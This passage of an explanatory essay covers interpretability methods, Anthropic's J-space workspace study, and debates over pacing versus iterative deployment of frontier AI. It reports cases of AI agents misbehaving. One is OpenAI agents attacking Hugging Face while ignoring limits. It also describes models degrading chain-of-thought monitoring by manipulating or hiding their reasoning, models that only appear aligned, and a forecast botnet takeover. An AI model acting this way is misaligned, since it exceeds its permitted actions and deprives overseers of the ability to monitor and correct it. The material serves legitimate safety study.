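| dog and truck | 0.70 (3) | 0.60 (3) | 1 (4.5) |
| dog and car | 0.75 (4) | 0.80 (5) | 1 (4.5) |
| cat and truck | 0.80 (5) | 0.70 (4) | 1 (4.5) |
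| cat and car | 0.90 (6) | 0.90 (6) | 1 (4.5) |

Four of network A's ranks differ from the human ranks by 1, so Σδ² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or about 0.89. This looks like good evidence that A organises the photographs much as people do.

Network B responds only to the background. The animals are on grass and the vehicles are on a road, so B produces one pattern for the dog and the cat and another for the car and the truck. B's ranks include ties, so the short formula does not apply, but their correlation with the human ranks is about 0.83. This is nearly as high as A's correlation, even though B does not respond to the objects.

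Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues have criticised representational similarity analysis because two systems can get a high score while relying on different features, if those features occur together in the stimuli, as animals and grass do here. Researchers can address this by adding a control condition, as in behavioural experiments. If the dog and the truck are shown on a road, the cat and the car are shown on grass, and people's ratings stay the same, B's score falls to about −0.41.

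Adding more photographs would guard against luck, but network B would still do well if every animal in the larger set were on grass. Luck is a real danger with only four photographs because there are just three ways to sort them into two pairs, so a network that sorted them at random would score 0.83 a third of the time. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, which compares brain scans, electrical recordings and network layers, uses 24 objects, which give 276 pairs.

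Another difficulty is that simple features can dominate the measured patterns, as Lampinen and colleagues pointed out in 2025. Imagine a network that looks at pictures of two shapes. It represents their colour with a value of 0 or 3, and whether the shapes match with a value of 0 or 1. The squared distance between the representations of two pictures is 9 if they differ only in colour, and 1 if they differ only in whether the shapes match. The table of distances would mostly reflect colour, even if the network's answers depended equally on both features.

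Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, reduced each of many vision networks to fewer than 10 dimensions with little effect on its similarity to the human brain. They conclude that very different systems arrive at a shared core of visual features. If so, this is an important discovery about vision. It also means that a high similarity score is little evidence of what else a network represents.

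### Aligning machine vision with human judgement

Real networks can also group pictures by features that people would ignore. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found that a standard image classifier represented lizards much like certain plants and fruits with similar textures, colours or backgrounds. They suspected that networks capture narrow categories, such as dog breeds, better than broad ones, such as animals.

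To test this, they showed 473 people sets of three photographs and asked which was the odd one out. The photographs in each set came from one, two or three categories. For each network, they calculated how similar its representations of each pair of photographs were, and counted the photograph outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time.

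When the pictures came from three different categories, the networks matched the majority human choice between 36% and 57% of the time. An individual person matched the rest of the group 62% of the time. When one picture came from a different category from the other two, several networks did about as well as people, and the best reached 94%, compared with 89% for people. So the networks were good at telling categories apart, but not at judging which categories belong together. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks.

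The researchers then tried to correct the problem, starting with a strong image model and an existing set of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about 1,854 pictures. They used these choices to learn a transformation, x′ = Wx + b, that adjusts the model's representation x of each picture so that the model's choices resemble people's. Agreement with people rose from 44% to 62%, close to the maximum of 67%, which is limited by how often people disagree with each other. The adjusted model then judged 10 million new sets of pictures, and the researchers trained other networks to reproduce its judgements.

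After this training, the networks matched the majority choice 66% to 69% of the time on pictures from three different categories, compared with 62% for individual people. The higher score does not mean the networks' choices are more human than a person's, because individual people sometimes disagree with the majority.

The networks also became less certain about the sets that took people longer to judge, although the training had not used response times. On pictures from three different categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the networks also became better at classifying images after seeing only one labelled example of each class. This is evidence that the broad categories were useful to the networks as well as familiar to people.

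Muttenthaler and colleagues do not claim that a network should match people perfectly. Human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between individuals and cultures, and the researchers did not account for how context changes what seems similar. A closer match also does not show that the networks reach their choices as people do, as network B illustrates.

### Reading information out of activity

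Unlike similarity analysis, which compares whole systems, a probe tests for one piece of information. Suppose researchers want to know whether a layer contains information about a sentence's tense. They run the network on 2,000 sentences, recording the layer's activity for each one and labelling it "past" or "present". They then train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activity. A common kind takes a weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, and predicts "past" if the total is positive. If the classifier does well on sentences that were not in its training set, the layer contains information about tense.

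*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, reports that work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers tested whether they could read syntactic categories, the roles of words or the length of a sentence from a layer's activity, and compiled a long list of what they found. Later studies of language models have found patterns that track places, times and whether a statement is true.

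A complicated probe may succeed mostly by learning the answers itself rather than by finding them in the network. Researchers can check for this by giving each word an arbitrary label and training the same probe to predict it. If the probe does nearly as well on these labels as on tense, its success on tense is weak evidence that the network represents tense. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, since the information may be present in a form that a simple probe cannot detect.

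Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. A mechanic can tell how fast an engine is turning from its sound, but muffling the sound does not slow the engine. Likewise, a probe might find information about tense that no later layer uses. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the output changes.

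### Changing the activity

The simplest intervention is ablation, in which researchers remove some activity to see what the network can no longer do. Steering adds a pattern of activity instead. Activation patching copies activity from one run of the network into another, which lets researchers find where a particular piece of information is.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt and save the model's activity at one layer and one position in the text. They then run the Eiffel Tower prompt, replace the activity at the same layer and position with the saved activity, and let the model finish. If the output is now "Rome", the activity there carried the information that determined the answer. If the output is still "Paris", they try another layer or position.

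The effect is usually partial, so researchers measure its size. Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.01 after the Eiffel Tower prompt and 0.93 after the Colosseum prompt, and patching raises the first probability to 0.70. The patch produced (0.70 − 0.01) / (0.93 − 0.01), or 75%, of the full difference.

Ku and colleagues compare these techniques with optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen brain cells. Pfungst used the same logic when he made the movements himself to show what Hans was responding to. An intervention supports a stronger claim than a probe does, but it still needs controls. Overwriting activity can put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and almost any damage may spoil an answer. As a check, researchers can change the activity by the same amount in a random direction. An ablation that has no effect is also hard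 to interpret, because another part of the network may be able to do the same job.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Inspecting units one by one does not solve this, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have units by using overlapping combinations of units, one for each concept. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

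A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a long list of patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, often many more than there are units, and rewrites each activity pattern x as a sum of a few of them:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

where f₁, f₂ and the rest are amounts that cannot fall below zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣf

where x̂ is the rewritten version of x. The first term penalises inaccuracy. The second penalises the total of the amounts, so most of them end up at zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. No one tells the autoencoder what the patterns should mean. Researchers look at the texts in which a pattern, or feature, is most active and give it a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

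By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, the technique worked on models with billions of weights. Researchers have also tested features by intervention and found that activating certain features makes a model behave more honestly or play a role. These tests matter because a name based on a handful of texts is only a guess about what the feature does.

The survey also lists problems with sparse autoencoders. Some features never become active, some duplicate each other, and some split one concept into several. The features can also change when training starts from different random numbers. This last problem is the most worrying, because if two runs on the same network produce different features, neither set can simply be an inventory of the network's concepts.

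### A workspace inside a language model

Global workspace theory holds that specialised systems do most of the brain's processing without our awareness, and that a small part of the information enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it. People can put this information into words, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for a comparable workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, chiefly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

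They started with the activity that a model could put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activity h_ℓ would alter the activity of the final layer, h_final, at the same point in the text and at later points. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

This kind of table of derivatives is called a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. Multiplying a pattern of activity by J_ℓ predicts its average effect on the final layer. The model's own output step then turns that prediction into a score for each word, giving a ranked list of words that the activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Because of the averaging, the list reflects the activity's general effect rather than its effect in one particular text.

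The method gives each word its own direction in the space of possible activity. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the patterns that combine a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in activity at any layer.

In one test, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" at the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone would be no better evidence than a probe provides, so the researchers swapped the amounts of activity in the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

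Exchanging "spider" for "ant" typically took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging "8" for "6", so the model seems to have identified the animal before it had the answer. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the activity for "8", both exchanges should work at the same layers.

The researchers also compared the J-space with the rest of the activity. For each of 90 prompts, they built a probe for the unspoken step without using the lens, then split the probe's pattern into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part changed the answer as intended in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the J-space fixed so that the change could not spread into it. Most of what the probe had found was readable but had little effect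 of its own. These figures support the warning from Lampinen and colleagues, since a method that looked only for the largest patterns would have missed the part that most affected the answer.

A further experiment showed that even a representation in the J-space can be readable without being used for a given task. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language of the passage, and Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, so the researchers could not tell from its presence which tasks depended on it.

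When the researchers suppressed the most active J-space directions throughout the text, Sonnet 4.5 could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative, but its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step dropped to near zero. Its accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the steps internally.

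The evidence that many parts of the model share this information is more mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full set of 192 tests also covered months, animals and numbers. Swaps succeeded in 76 tests, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens may not capture how it represents them.

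The researchers take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. They do not claim that it reproduces the full structure that the theory attributes to the brain, or that watching the J-space would be enough to catch a model with harmful plans. A harmful behaviour that had become routine might bypass the J-space, as continuing a Spanish passage does. The lens can identify only concepts that match a single token, and it does not show how concepts relate to one another. Some of its lists make no sense to the researchers.

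Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern form of global workspace theory, examined the results at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but also describe several differences from the brain. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all, which they call ignition. In their first draft, they objected that the study had not shown ignition, and Anthropic's researchers added analyses while corresponding with them.

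In one analysis, Gurnee and colleagues blended the input codes for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it settled close to the pattern for one country or the other. This resembles ignition, although the researchers say it is unclear whether it matches the sharp competition in the brain.

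People can usually hold three or four items in working memory, while about 25 words were active in the J-space at once. Many of those words belonged to the same idea, and a later analysis found about six separate ideas. Dehaene and Naccache still see a key difference: the brain sustains its activity through loops, whereas a language model passes information through its layers in one direction and can loop only by reading back the text it has written. Their commentary is informed criticism rather than a replication, and they have a stake in the theory.

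### How much these methods explain

Outside researchers cannot repeat the workspace study on Claude because its weights are private. They can try the method on other models, since Anthropic published the code and helped set up a demonstration on models with public weights. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one of these models. The example is useful for checking that the lens works outside Claude, but it cannot confirm the figures for Claude.

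Even developers with full access can only partly explain their models. Gurnee and colleagues can read and change the contents of the J-space, but they do not know what causes information to enter it. They also cannot predict whether the model will need the J-space for a new task.

In their survey, Barez and colleagues reach a similar judgement about the whole field. They describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it could widen as models grow. Researchers now have methods for finding features, tracing the steps of particular computations and testing them by intervention. But Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether these methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly, such as a model that only appears to share its developer's aims. They also list false confidence as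 a risk, because people may rely on explanations that are incomplete or wrong.

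## The case for understanding systems before releasing them

If a model can do more than anyone can explain, its developer could hold it back until the explanations catch up. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Developers are making neural networks more capable faster than anyone is learning to explain them.
2. Systems that nobody can explain sometimes fail in ways that tests did not foresee.
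3. Some of these failures would do harm that nobody could undo.
4. Avoiding such harm is worth the cost of a delay.
5. So developers should not release a system until they have good evidence that it will not cause such harm.

The first three premises are empirical, so measurements or experience could show them to be false. The fourth is a value judgement. People often leave it out, but the conclusion does not follow without it, because delay also harms people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who shares that expectation could accept all three empirical premises and still want an early release.

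The argument also assumes that a delay would produce the evidence. Suppose that releasing a system now has a probability p of causing irreversible harm of size H, that a period of study would lower the probability to q, and that people lose benefits worth C while they wait. On average, waiting is worthwhile if

(p − q) × H > C

In an invented case, releasing a system now has a 2% chance (p) of causing 1,000 units of harm (H), and waiting six months to study it causes a loss of 4 units (C). If study halves the risk, waiting prevents 10 units of expected harm, which outweighs the loss. If study teaches nobody anything, the risk after study (q) is still 2%, so waiting loses 4 units and prevents no harm. The danger may then justify never releasing the system, but it doesn't justify delaying the release by six months.

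Some people would reject this sort of calculation altogether, either because they think no benefit could make up for the worst outcomes or because the people who would suffer in a catastrophe did not agree to the risk. Even those who accept it cannot estimate the numbers with any confidence. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". Rules made early, on weak evidence, may prove useless or harmful, but AI systems may cause harm before strong evidence is available. The case for understanding first is partly a view about who should bear this uncertainty. Under this approach, developers would have to produce evidence of safety, whereas at present people who fear a system often have to produce evidence of danger.

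### Why explanation might fall behind

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, wrote an editorial in *Science* in June 2026. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI is outpacing people's grasp of how it works and that the time left to understand it is running short.

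One reason to understand systems before releasing them is the use of AI to build and evaluate AI. People learn something from designing a test, even if the model fails it. When one model tests another, the people in charge may learn only the score, and they then have two systems to explain. The two models may also share a blind spot if they learned from similar text. TechRadar's summary describes AI systems as already designing and refining others independently, which probably overstates the matter. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Amodei, who is not complacent about this, describes the process as beginning and not yet fully autonomous.

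Another is the growth of societies of agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers and exchange messages with each other. Most of the experiments described so far tested one model at a time. Even a complete explanation of one agent might not predict how a thousand would behave when exchanging messages.

A third reason to understand AI systems before releasing them is that they are getting better at modelling people, including their fears, uncertainty and need to belong, while people are not improving as much at modelling AI systems. This could undermine evaluation, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing can use many more cues than Clever Hans could, and its testers may be no more aware of giving them than his questioners were.

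The editorial gives reasons to expect a widening gap. Jakub Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) comes closer to evidence, because he is OpenAI's chief scientist and describes what has happened to one of the company's own tools. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", that large training runs are in effect experiments with sometimes surprising results, and that these results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation, which is how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. He doubts that they will develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI.

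Without a theory, OpenAI has to watch what its models do, and it has relied mainly on their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The idea is to reward a model only for its results, so that training gives it no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of its reasoning and a monitor may be able to read the plan there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable.

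Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so the reasoning is no longer fully separate from what training rewards. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more of it without writing it down. He hopes that monitors with access to a network's internal activity will restore some of the lost reliability.

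If he is right, saying that explanation lags behind capability understates the problem, because OpenAI's understanding is getting worse on this point. His essay cites internal evaluations without giving their results, so outsiders cannot tell how much has been lost. But the admission is more credible than a boast would be, because a company has little to gain from announcing that its main safety tool is becoming less effective.

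### How a model can pass its tests and still fail

Pachocki describes two mechanisms that could produce the unforeseen failures assumed in this argument. Both concern alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do the right thing by human standards.

In one method, developers reward a model for behaviour that fits a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI system. This works well in the average case, but its success depends on which situations came up in training and how the model generalizes to others. Pachocki gives the example of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, in which the agents refrained from manipulating people but ignored other limits.

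The other method gives a model a generally well-behaved character during its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Later training on very hard tasks can erode this character, so that the model still produces reasoning that sounds principled but learns to make it support whatever achieves the goal.

In either case, a tester who tried only ordinary situations would see good behaviour. The International AI Safety Report 2026 uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice. Poor tests can make a system look safer than it is, but they can also make it look more capable than it is, in which case it may be less able to do harm than its scores suggest. So weak evaluation is a reason for uncertainty, and it becomes a reason for delay only when combined with the premise about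 irreversible harm.

That premise is the least settled of the three. Publishing a model's weights is certainly irreversible, but the claim that catastrophic harm would follow is a forecast. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this.

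### Better science or slower development

Cognitive scientists have supplied much of the evidence that tests mislead, but this does not mean that they want a halt. Melanie Mitchell's six principles are about how to test a model, and none covers when a company should release it. In a public debate in Toronto in June 2023, she and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued against the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, while Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell's position is consistent, because a person can think that the tests are poor and also doubt that the systems could end civilisation.

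She asks for slower and more careful science, and cognitive science is very slow. The large replication of the hill experiment with infants came 17 years after the original. Requiring a comparable level of agreement before each release would in practice be a ban. A company or regulator can use the methods in the previous two sections to judge how good a piece of evidence is, but not to decide how much evidence is enough.

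Bengio and others ask for slower development. In March 2023 he signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on safety protocols that independent experts would audit. It said governments should impose the pause if the laboratories would not stop. The letter covered only the training of future systems, not the use of existing ones, and the laboratories did not pause.

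In October 2025, a shorter statement from the same institute replaced the fixed period with a condition, and Bengio signed it too. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. This is much closer to the argument above, except that the condition applies to building a system as well as releasing it. It also avoids a weakness of the 2023 letter, since nobody had shown that six months would be enough to learn anything in particular.

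Bengio has also proposed that developers build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely various explanations and predictions are to be true but would have no goals of its own. It could check the actions that other AI systems propose and block those that looked too dangerous. If it worked, people would not need to understand every agent in detail, though they would need very good reasons to trust the Scientist AI.

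### Laboratory leaders who ask for a slower pace

The people who run AI laboratories accept many of the same premises while continuing to build. Amodei's position has changed considerably in about eighteen months. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that AI progress could not be stopped but could be steered, and that research into how networks work internally was in a race with their growing abilities. He wanted developers to be able to check a model for most kinds of problem before release, much as a doctor checks a patient with a brain scan, and hoped this would be possible by 2027. He asked for more research, light disclosure rules and limits on chip exports to China, but not for slower development at home.

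By June 2026, Amodei was asking for compulsory tests and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

In September he concluded that companies had to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI development (recursive self-improvement) and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. He insisted that this "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress.

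The proposal has three parts: embedded evaluators in every leading company, agreed standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for others. The evaluators come from an outside body, such as the nonprofit METR, and have continuing access to the company, much as employees do. They verify that the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

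Evaluators would understand a system better if they had access to its training. An evaluator who could see what the company rewarded could predict errors from it, as McCoy and colleagues did for GPT-4. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes Amodei as saying that evaluators with this access can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts".

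Amodei says he did not support a pause in 2023 because he saw little use for the extra time. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the formula, he thinks the difference between p and q used to be close to zero and has become large.

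Amodei's point is a good reason to ask what a delay is for, but it undervalues research on older models. GPT-4's bias towards probable outputs persisted in o1, so findings about one model can still apply to later ones. His point is more persuasive for deception and for attacks by groups of agents, because researchers can hardly study these in systems that are incapable of them.

Pachocki doubts that waiting would be so productive. He observes that progress in alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. For example, training on human feedback made the early assistants possible, and chain-of-thought monitoring depended on the arrival of reasoning models. If better safety methods tend to need better models, a long pause would bring diminishing returns. He and Amodei may both be right, since researchers can still have plenty to learn from existing models even if some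 discoveries require new ones. Pachocki recommends both steering and slowing down. He writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards.

### From calls to commitments

In November 2026 Amodei gave specific figures for his proposal. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and that the wait could get longer. The rule exempts work on alignment and security. Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days.

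Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Its waiting periods are short compared with the year or two that he hoped in September to gain. Even if each wait delayed progress by its full length, it would take 26 waits of 14 days, or about four of 90 days, to add up to a year. Two weeks is also too short to explain much of what a model does. At four hours per short prompt, in line with Anthropic's March 2025 estimate, one researcher could trace the model's computation on about 20 prompts in two working weeks, although the tools have presumably improved since then. Two weeks is more plausible as time for running tests and fixing the problems they find.

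The 14-day rule applies inside Anthropic. It does not require the company to wait before releasing a model to the public, though most people who say that understanding should come first are thinking of public release. An internal rule makes some sense, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and holding a model back from customers would not have prevented the attack. If the greatest danger comes from models that help to build their successors, the important decision is when to start using them for that.

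In late November, as thezvi reported in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its models after initial training had improved over time. It called on other companies to do the same and proposed this as a different way to measure the pace, since a steep fall in perplexity would show that a company was moving fast. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average error on a text. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. At a probability of 0.01, its perplexity is 100.

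The measure has the advantage of being a single number, but companies would have to calculate it on the same text and adjust for differences in how their models divide text into tokens. It would also miss abilities that come from later training, including much of the improvement in reasoning. It measures only how fast prediction improves, so two companies with identical curves could understand their models to very different degrees.

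### What one company gives up by slowing down

Critics of a pause say that a company that slows down on its own gives the lead to someone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each choose to race or to go slowly. If both go slowly, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company gets more by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer 3.

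Pachocki describes his own company, OpenAI, in similar terms. He does not claim that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice, but OpenAI is directing its research towards automated AI research because he believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier.

A company can escape the trap if it can promise to go slowly as long as its rival does too, and if each can check on the other. Both then choose between payoffs of 3 and 2. Embedded evaluators would help them check, which is why Amodei sees them as the basis for any agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

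Governments have been less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Without the two governments, coordination will probably remain limited to a few American companies.

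In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely, adding that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to separate these reasons. If rivals are the only obstacle, Amodei should say that he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would oppose even that, his argument rests on the benefits and on his belief in safety, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei holds that belief or how he would discover that it was wrong. This seems to be the right question to press, because a company's promise to stop when a system becomes unsafe is only as good as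 its ability to recognise that the system is unsafe, and the argument's own premises give reason to doubt that ability.

How much a slowdown helps competitors depends on how long it lasts and how far behind they are. Alberto thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind to threaten their position. If so, a wait of two weeks or even 90 days would probably not let China overtake them. A company could lose more ground to a close American competitor. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

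Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, because defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and to protect against hostile or uncontrolled agents. In the formula, C would then have to include attacks that a delayed model could have prevented, and it might be large. The argument works best for a model that defenders can rely on, so it gives little support to releasing one whose alignment is in doubt. Pachocki also warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

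### Suspicions of self-interest

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary in a technology newsletter, treats the essay as the latest in a long series of warnings that also advertise the product's power. Nobody outside the company saw the original date for the postponed training run or will see the run begin. Anthropic had released new versions of two models on 9 November. The share price rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

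The same newsletter's author believes that the delay was real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress and cost it revenue. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did so, which the newsletter's author dismissed as a promise the company would never have to keep. The November commitments are small, but they do not depend on anyone else.

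Whether explanation lags behind capability does not depend on who benefits from saying so, and Bengio reached similar conclusions without a frontier model to sell. Self-interest matters much more when a company asks the public to trust it to keep a promise. Amodei seems to agree, since Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

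Much therefore depends on the embedded evaluators. Anthropic says it has begun working with them, but Mowshowitz reports that the laboratories are not granting the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He still thinks letting evaluators in at all is good. But an evaluator who can see only what the company chooses to show cannot tell whether the company is following its own rules, and can do little to test its claims to understand its models.

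## The case for releasing systems step by step

OpenAI also admits that nobody can foresee everything a new model will do, but it treats this as a reason to release models gradually. Under this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, a developer should test a model, offer it to a limited number of people, watch what they do with it, and improve the safeguards before widening access or releasing a more powerful one.

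### Learning from use

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to deploy weaker systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than people, so that nobody would have only "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give people time to adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were still fairly low, and would let them enjoy the benefits of AI sooner.

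Two months later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI added that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory, because it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model. OpenAI still saw value in testing, and had spent more than six months making GPT-4, its latest model, safer before releasing it.

Some simple arithmetic supports the claim about laboratories. Suppose that a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of a million. The chance of seeing at least one such answer in n conversations is

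1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ

If a system gives a dangerous answer on average once per million conversations, testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing one. With a million conversations the chance is about 63%, and in ten million there will be about ten dangerous answers. Testers can improve their chances by trying to provoke dangerous answers, but only the kinds they have thought of.

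OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks that research had suggested, such as political disinformation. It stopped hundreds of people who tried to misuse the model, but many of them wanted it for other purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A pilot study found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

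This is good evidence that seeing how people use a model can correct its developer's expectations, although OpenAI gave no breakdown of the cases, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the misuse was unexpected. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model to everyone, because GPT-3 began as a private trial with a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed developers' planned uses and limited their usage.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, objects that gradual release may expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him as calling OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". In the example above, ten real people receive the dangerous answers. If the answers are bad advice, the developer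 may be able to fix the problem before it does much damage. If one of them helps somebody start an epidemic, the developer learns of the problem too late to prevent the harm. The case for iterative deployment is therefore strongest for failures that are mild, noticeable and reversible.

### GPT-2 and the dispute over its history

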